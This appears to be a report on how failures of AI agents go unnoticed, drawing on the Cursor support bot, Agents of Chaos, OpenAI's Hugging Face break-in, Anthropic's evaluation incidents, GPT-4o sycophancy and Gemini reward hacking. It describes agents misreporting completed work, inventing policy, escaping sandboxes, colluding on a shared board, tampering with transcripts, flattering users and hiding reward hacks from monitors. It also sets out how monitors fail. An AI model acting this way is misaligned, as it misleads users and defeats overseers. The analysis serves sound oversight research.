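Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them, who posted as BrokenToasterOven, wrote to customer support and quickly got an answer from "Sam", without suspecting that Sam was an AI bot. Sam wrote that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature" (CCStartup, 2025).

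No such policy existed. After the user posted about the exchange on Reddit, others took it as official confirmation of a change, and some reported canceling their subscriptions. eWeek reports that cofounder Michael Truell then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." According to Fortune, the complaint, the cancellations and the correction all happened in a single week. It is unclear when the bot first gave this answer or how many customers received it. Truell later wrote on Hacker News that a change to login security had caused the logouts, and that Cursor now labels AI-written support replies.

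Cursor therefore had two faults, and the second helped to hide the first. A company's support desk is part of its observer because it collects users' reports of trouble. BrokenToasterOven reported a fault accurately, and Sam replied that the logouts were "expected behavior". Such reports are of little use if a bot explains them away before an engineer reads them. A count of messages that mentioned logouts could have revealed the problem whatever Sam replied.

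Sam's answer was fail-plausible in Wu's sense, but customers disliked it, so it did not stay hidden for long. If Sam had promised something generous, as the refund agent did, Anysphere might have learned of it much later.

### What researchers found when they checked

Customer reports show that such failures happen, but not how an agent's statements compare with the state of its system. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in a realistic setting with OpenClaw, the framework that Wu also uses. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on its own virtual machine. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

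In one of the 11 case studies, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent named Ash and asked it to keep the password secret. Another person, Ash's owner, administered the agent. The researcher later asked Ash to delete the email, but it had no tool to do so. After she pressed it, Ash reset its local email software and said the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had also cut Ash off from its email, so it could no longer check.

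In another case, Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them demanded that it delete what it had stored. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", although the current session still contained the whole conversation. A second researcher noticed the contradiction. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. It could not enforce this because it had no way to block incoming messages.

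A statement can also mislead by omission. When a researcher asked Ash to keep monitoring a file, it started two background scripts that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" The setup was complete, but the message didn't mention that a short request had put a permanent load on the owner's server.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. All three cases involved the same agent, which researchers were deliberately putting under pressure. Later experiments provide rates for narrower tasks.

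*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing sets of files, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. When the agent falsely claimed a full review, it was also more likely to miss planted defects than in runs where it opened every file.

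*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested nine deployments of language models on a scripted task with an unfinished step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The researchers made both changes together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. But Ash also lacked the tool it needed, and Replit's agent lacked the documentation. An operator could treat a missing tool as a reason to check the agent's report more closely.

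### Why the report fails along with the work

The stuck ZooKeeper leader's heartbeats were accurate but uninformative, because they came from simple code unrelated to its main work. An agent's report describes the work, but it comes from the same model that did it, using much the same information. If that information is wrong or incomplete, both the work and the report can be wrong.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this connection. Suppose an agent carries out 2,000 tasks and fails at 100 of them, and 95% of its reports are accurate. If the 100 inaccurate reports are spread evenly across all tasks, only five of the failed tasks appear as successes. If they all concern failed tasks, every failure appears as a success, and the reports are useless for finding failures even though they are still 95% accurate.

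Asking the agent to check again only sometimes helps. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent for every email from a 12-hour period and received six. When he asked it to cross-check, it returned 18. Someone without access to the mailbox could not have known whether either list was complete.

A second agent may repeat the first one's mistake. Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents asked that account for confirmation and accepted its answer, then treated each other's agreement as further support. They were right to reject the email, but the same check would have reassured them even if someone had hijacked the account.

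An agent's trace can contain information that its final report leaves out. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a file with the same name as a trusted software module, so that a program would load the planted code instead. The code ran in 62 trials. The agent mentioned a security risk at some point in 46 of these, but it mentioned the issue in only 13 final reports, and in some of those it falsely denied that the code had run. A person or an LLM judge who read the whole trace would have found many more warnings than one who read only the final report.

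### Comparing the claim with a record

The remedy is to check the agent's claims against a system of record, the authoritative source for the fact in question. Such a source existed for most of the false claims above.

| Agent's claim | Record to compare it with | Who could consult it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit tests passed | The test program's own output | The user |
| No rollback is possible | The list of checkpoints | The user |
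| Cursor allows one device per subscription | The login code, or the staff responsible for it | The company |
| The secret is gone | The mailbox on the provider's website | The agent's owner |
| The review covered every file | The log of files opened | The operator |

The harness can make some of these comparisons automatically. For example, when an agent writes that the tests passed, the harness can run them and attach the result. The comparison should not go through the agent, so SaaStr recommends backup procedures that do not rely on an AI system's knowledge.

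The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Replit's agent had been adding invented people to the database, so a count of its entries could have looked normal before the deletion. In the module test, the planted code left a marker file to show that it had run. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a task summary in another. A check of only the final files would have missed this evidence, but a separate log of file changes preserved it.

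Records can also go out of date. In July 2025, Replit's guide described a rollback that included database changes. Its 2026 documentation describes rollbacks that leave the database unchanged by default, with a separate procedure for restoring production data. An agent that repeated the older guide would now falsely reassure its user.

Many claims have no record to check them against. No log can confirm that an agent deleted a database because it "panicked", and a promise to stop responding cannot be tested until someone sends another message. A log of opened files can show that an agent skipped a file, but not that it read the others carefully. Cursor's customers had a similar difficulty. The device limit was supposed to be new, so its absence from a published list of rules would not have disproved it. Anysphere could have withheld any statement about policy that Sam could not link to a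 written rule, but this would have blocked correct answers to questions that no written rule covered, as well as the false one.

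## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: warning signs that were not put together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Unlike Replit's and Cursor's customers, who learned that an agent had misled them because they were using it, Hugging Face was not using the agents that harmed it. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 lists several signs of trouble that its staff had noticed in the weeks before the break-in.

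### A hacking test with a shared message board

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. But all the sandboxes got software from one internal service, Artifactory.

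In May, during training runs, agents that could not find a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. The notes grew into a message board. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through the same service. OpenAI had not authorized the message board or the internet access.

An unreleased research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. Many of the agents were probably working on impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI's products kept working normally throughout, so the incident did not show up in their uptime or error rates.

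### What people noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team observes both |
| June 27 | Agents scan the internal network | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent traffic makes Artifactory unavailable | After an alert on July 5, responders find a serious compromise and rebuild the service |
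| July 7 | Cyber evaluations restart | OpenAI has approved the restart |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out, and OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raises an alert, and responders begin stopping the runs |
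| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

The alert on July 19 concerned unusual use of internal credentials and did not point to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21 and acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own servers.

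The silence span depends on which failure an operator counts and who has to notice it. An agent posted the first note on the board on May 12, and an OpenAI team noticed the activity about two weeks later. The span was 69 days if it ended only when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. OpenAI took nine days to recognize the break-in, while Hugging Face recognized it within about two days.

### An outage that led to the wrong repair

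On July 4 a service became unavailable because it had too much traffic. This ordinary operational failure prompted a closer look at the agents' activity than any behavioral monitor had. OpenAI's behavioral monitors were language models that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

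A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have found plenty to flag. One agent that found the board during the July runs wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Some agents declined to take part, while others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

After the outage, the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They removed the login that the sandboxes shared, blocked the route to administrator access and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board. These repairs were sensible for a compromised server, but the response leaders did not know about the board or understand its importance, even though responders had already traced activity to it on June 27.

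The agents had internet access again early on July 8 and set up a new board later that day. The repair had not changed their tasks or their tendency to look for a way around them. Wu likewise saw failures return in his assistant after he had fixed only the trigger. The research model had also gone through training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some unauthorized communication. Acting on the May observation might therefore have kept the model from learning some of the behavior and prevented the later damage.

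### Evidence divided between teams

The team that noticed the board in May had evidence about how agents behaved. On June 27, the responders had evidence of a network attack, which they connected to the evaluation and the board. On July 5, the responders had evidence of a compromised server. Together, these observations showed that agents were cooperating without permission, reaching the internet and taking control of internal systems.

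Each observation was easier to dismiss on its own. An evaluation that asks agents to hack will produce suspicious activity even when it is working as intended, so a security alert there is weaker evidence of a problem than it would be elsewhere. This may have influenced the on-call staff's advice on June 27, though OpenAI does not give their reasons.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much pooling can matter. Suppose the odds that agents have escaped their limits are initially 1 to 100, and that each of three independent signals is five times as likely if they have. The combined odds are

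(1/100) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1.25

One signal raises the probability from about 1% to 5%, while all three raise it to 56%. It would be reasonable for a team to let the evaluation continue after seeing one signal, but not after seeing all three. Two of OpenAI's signals involved the same message board, so the signals were not fully independent, and pooling them would have raised the probability by less than this.

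Panorama automatically pools reports from different programs, but those reports share a format and name the component they concern. A researcher's observation of odd behavior and a security tool's alert share no such format. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behavior does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognizing such behavior may take several specialist teams. Further evidence was outside OpenAI, at Hugging Face.

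Better information sharing might still not have been enough. On June 27 the responders knew about both the network activity and the message board, but the run continued.

### Was this a gray failure?

A gray failure requires a dissatisfied user, and Hugging Face neither used nor operated the evaluation. It knew that an AI agent was attacking its servers but not whose agent it was, so it could not judge OpenAI's system. If the definition included anyone a system affects, July 11 to 13 would count as a gray failure, because Hugging Face was suffering harm that OpenAI's monitoring missed. That extension seems sensible for agents that can act on the wider internet.

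The June 27 alert came from a security tool that had detected a real problem. People investigated it and decided to let the run continue. This does not fit even the wider definition. The cloud model, in which the reactor follows the observer, barely accounts for a correct alarm that a person dismisses. The incident also was not a silent failure in Wu's sense, because the signal reached people who could have acted.

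IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on signals that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI largely accepts the criticism. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

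That explanation fits the weeks before the restart better than the days after it. Before July 8, OpenAI's main problem was that people failed to interpret and share what they had already observed. From July 8 until July 19, it was a lack of detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

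### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. It offers four pieces of evidence:

- Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the models' high-risk output in ExploitGym.
- In a new evaluation, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests when they ran with a production harness and system prompt.
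- Auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
- The chain-of-thought monitoring in use by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The filters provide the weakest support. ExploitGym consists of hacking, so a filter that flags hacking would also flag an agent doing what OpenAI had asked. It could have stopped the evaluation, but it would not have distinguished the incident from a normal run.

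The harness result concerns prevention more than detection. OpenAI calls both this result and the auto-review result preliminary, and its report does not include the number of runs or the false alarm rate. Auto-review at least evaluates individual actions, so it could in principle distinguish an attack on an outside company from one on the assigned target.

The claim about chain-of-thought monitoring is the most relevant. During its investigation, OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. If the deployed system includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident probably overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. The estimate also covers only the page to the security team. A page by early July 10 would have given staff time to prevent the break-in, but the June 27 alert gave them two weeks and the break-in still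 happened.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. This reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI says it had focused such monitoring on internal coding work rather than research evaluations.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. About 1,200 agents used this board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

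The agents were mostly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. They could already produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not do this. This was a fault in the evaluation, and the researchers who relied on its scores were its users in the usual sense. An agent that cheated could have received a passing score that looked like a genuine success.

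The agents' belief about the scorer also led them to tamper with the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls with false recorded details. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. But such tampering would undermine any check of an agent's claims against its trace.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the two groups are describing different records or different kinds of tampering. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which remained candid. OpenAI tries not to train models on this reasoning, because training can distort what a monitor reads there.

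Wijk and colleagues also found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspect an outside process ended the runs but could not identify it. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, and it may have ended partly for a reason unrelated to detection.

The agreed scope of the investigation excluded OpenAI's response, its planned fixes and the effectiveness of its safeguards, although the investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and because it had taken part in the incident, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

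### The monitoring OpenAI added

By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, automated probes that test its controls, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

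Other changes concern how staff respond to alerts. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on June 27, who saw no need to stop the run, would have been expected to pause it without evidence of a false alarm.

On July 19, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. If the alert had paged staff immediately and the 30-minute rule had applied, the runs would have paused by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

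OpenAI is also defining which teams must respond when a model misbehaves, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. This addresses the division between teams more directly than additional sensors do. In August, OpenAI was still building some parts, including software that ends an evaluation when paged staff do not respond.

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by late October the layered monitoring began with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring that existed on or before July 21 but did not evaluate the later changes.

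### How Anthropic found its own cases

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports finding six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The six runs formed three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic identified all three by July 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

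The cause of Anthropic's incidents was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. This assessment is fair for much of what happened, but in the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that its target was real and still continued.

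Nobody had complained, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security systems detected the package and removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The detection did not lead Anthropic to the evaluation that had produced the package.

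For about three months, neither the operator nor the known victims recognized these failures. Because no verdicts conflicted, the failures do not meet even the wider definition of gray failure. The evidence was in stored transcripts, but random checks would probably have missed it. Six of the 141,006 runs were relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including even one. Anthropic found the runs quickly because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

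Anthropic rightly contrasts its proactive review with OpenAI's discovery through an alert, but the review began only after another company's incident had become public. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time and checking every internet connection before testing would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now plans to expand its continuous monitoring of transcripts.

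In the third incident, an internal research model concluded that the system it had entered was real and stopped its attack. It behaved better than the other two models, but it did not alert anyone. Anthropic and Irregular learned only from the July review that the connection was open.

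## GPT-4o and Gemini 4 Argon: signals that improved while behavior got worse

During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' written reasoning stayed candid, and OpenAI tries to keep it candid by not training on it. A developer who trains a model on a signal has less reason to trust the signal afterward, because training can improve the signal without improving the behavior. This happened in April 2025 with users' ratings of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It also happened with a model's own reasoning, in a training run that Google described in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

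### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent, so any harm came from what it told people. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of honest advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

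OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

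A hypothetical example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which means when w is above one third. Starting from w = 0.1, a change that adds 0.15 leaves the honest answer ahead. Two such changes bring w to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

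OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Earlier research makes it plausible that the ratings played a role. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed the human preference judgments that developers use in training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

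### Favorable tests and uneasy testers

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI uses A/B tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had also trained the GPT-4o update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to earn those ratings, so a good result was weak evidence that its answers had improved.

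Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The fault was therefore extrinsic in Mogul's terms, like most of the silent violations that Lou and colleagues studied.

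A standard sycophancy test might not have caught the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used two existing sycophancy benchmarks to test models before and after training on user feedback. In one, the user asks a quiz question and suggests a right or wrong answer. In the other, the user shows the model a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, sometimes adding "I really like" it, and a second model judges whether the feedback became more positive. Training barely changed the scores, but a model can pass both benchmarks and still encourage someone in a reckless plan.

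OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### When the user's view is misleading

Huang and colleagues recommend that an observer approximate the user's view, because a cloud customer can reliably tell when the service fails. A virtual machine either reaches its disk or does not, and the customer can see which. OpenAI's A/B test followed this advice fairly closely, since it measured how real users responded to the real model. But a person judges a chat model's answer by reading it, and a flattering answer can read better than an honest one. A user who gives an encouraging answer a thumbs-up may discover weeks later that the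 advice was bad, or may never discover it.

During the A/B test, users seemed satisfied and most of OpenAI's metrics looked good, so by the strict definition this was at most a latent fault. The disagreement was within OpenAI, where testers were uneasy despite the metrics. A gray failure began only when users of the released model objected, and it ended within about three days of the first release, when OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

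The users were not entirely wrong, since their feedback after release helped OpenAI recognize the problem, just as users' reports later exposed faults in Claude Code that Anthropic's tests had missed. OpenAI was misled by one measure of users' views, their quick ratings of single answers. In its first account, OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight instead. This should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with advice whose harm they never notice. Once long-term satisfaction is part of the reward, a model can also learn to satisfy users without serving them well.

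OpenAI's other promises depend less on ratings. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavior even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. The blocking rule addresses the April decision most directly, because the testers formed their doubts after training ended, and the model had not been optimized for their approval.

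### Google's penalty on a model's reasoning

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. Developers penalize such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning.

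Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small existing run that was not part of Argon or any other production model. Google used the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on reasoning. Three measurements changed between the start and the end of the run.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
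|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Down 61% from the starting level |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% from the starting level |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks |

The first figure is a 61% fall in hacking-related terms, not in the number of hacks the model mentions. The third is a share of the hacks rather than of all the model's work. Suppose the model initially hacks 100 tasks and the number of hacks grows by 26%, the same rate as the telltale features. At the start it mentions about 89 hacks and conceals 11, and at the end it mentions about 80 of 126 and conceals 46. On this assumption, the hacks it mentions fall by only a tenth, while those it conceals quadruple. Anyone who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement.

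To see why the penalty can have this effect, suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time and a hack always succeeds. Success earns a reward of 1, and the penalty is 0.8.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hacks and mentions it in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hacks without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

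The penalty lowers the reward for an open hack below that for honest work, as its designers would want. But it doesn't lower the reward for a silent hack, which is now the highest of the three. Without the penalty, open and silent hacks get the same reward, so training gives the model no direct reason to stop mentioning its hacks.

This account fits Google's comparison with a similar run, in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison used only one small run of each kind, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

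Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had shown in March 2025 that a model under this kind of pressure can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* cites that finding as the reason for the company's policy against grading reasoning (CoT stands for chain of thought, and RL for reinforcement learning).

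### A failing disk does not learn from its monitor

Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's second account of GPT-4o reminded him of "a good outage postmortem". The missing check and dismissed warnings would be familiar to cloud engineers, but the cause was different from that of the Azure failure. EN3 had not changed in a way that made Azure's manager count it as healthy after a reboot. The free-space figure that the manager lacked would have remained just as informative after repeated crashes.

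Training removes this stability. When a developer puts a monitor's score into the reward, training acts as the reactor and changes the model until the score improves. The score can improve through a change in the model's behavior or in the evidence that reaches the monitor. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that further training against an imperfect monitor can therefore make a model less safe by making it better at evading detection.

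Engineers can also tune a cloud service to look good on a metric, but they have to decide to do it. Reinforcement learning tunes a model this way over many attempts, without anyone intending the result.

This complicates the cloud literature's main advice, which is to collect more kinds of evidence and connect them to a reactor. A new behavioral signal that helps catch faults is, for the same reason, tempting to use as a reward. Using it that way may reduce the faults for a while, but the developer then needs other evidence to tell whether they really declined. Google could recognize silent hacking only from evidence outside the reasoning, such as the features of the solutions.

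A signal may be affected even if it is not the target, provided the model can infer what its graders prefer. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested models from successive stages of training in situations where two authorities preferred different behavior. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over the other authority's. Where no grader was involved, the gaps between the authorities stayed small. The models' honesty in alignment evaluations also depended on what they thought the grader rewarded, so a good score may not predict how a model behaves when it expects no grader.

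### Can a signal stay informative outside training?

A developer can respond by keeping some signals out of the reward and using them only to detect problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why written reasoning suits this purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, so the reasoning may contain things that training would penalize in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. On hard tasks, a model also needs to write out its reasoning because it cannot carry out long chains of steps without using the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it often writes out its reasoning but doesn't need to.

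OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the broadest evidence. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated or relied on a planted hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those limited to its actions and answers. OpenAI also found no material decline in monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, and monitorability rose at the start of training.

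In one of its smaller experiments, OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions after it had finished a task, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they could read only its reply. Training shapes the reply to look good, so this difference is consistent with the idea that reasoning stays more informative because developers leave it out of the reward.

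Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also found the reasoning of several leading models highly monitorable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they used a language model to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. They caution that the scores measure a model's default behavior and do not replace tests on models trying to evade a monitor.

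It is less clear whether models could evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats that limitation as reassuring. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at controlling its reasoning, better than any current model as of October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

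The evidence does not extend to sycophancy, the behavior that spoiled GPT-4o. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a task that tests whether a monitor can recognize sycophancy from a model's reasoning. Flattery takes little planning, so a model may not need to write about it. A developer who keeps reasoning out of training still needs another way to detect sycophancy.

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways that training can still put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning when the reward excludes it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can alter the reasoning too. And if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and repair tasks that reward cheating, they may end up favoring models whose cheating the monitor cannot detect. Korbak and colleagues also think a developer might reasonably train on the reasoning if doing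 so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

### Accidental training on reasoning

Developers do not always know which signals have entered training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given graders access to the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of the models' training. It discovered this with a new automated system that searched past runs. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

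OpenAI gave its analysis to outside researchers before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with it. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models stayed about as monitorable as before on the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan, Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result.

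The review describes a case that this evidence could miss. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed something like this at about 3%. If it did, the main loss would be a warning about the model's aims. The reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model took it.

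Anthropic made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

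## How to define and measure an agent's behavioral health

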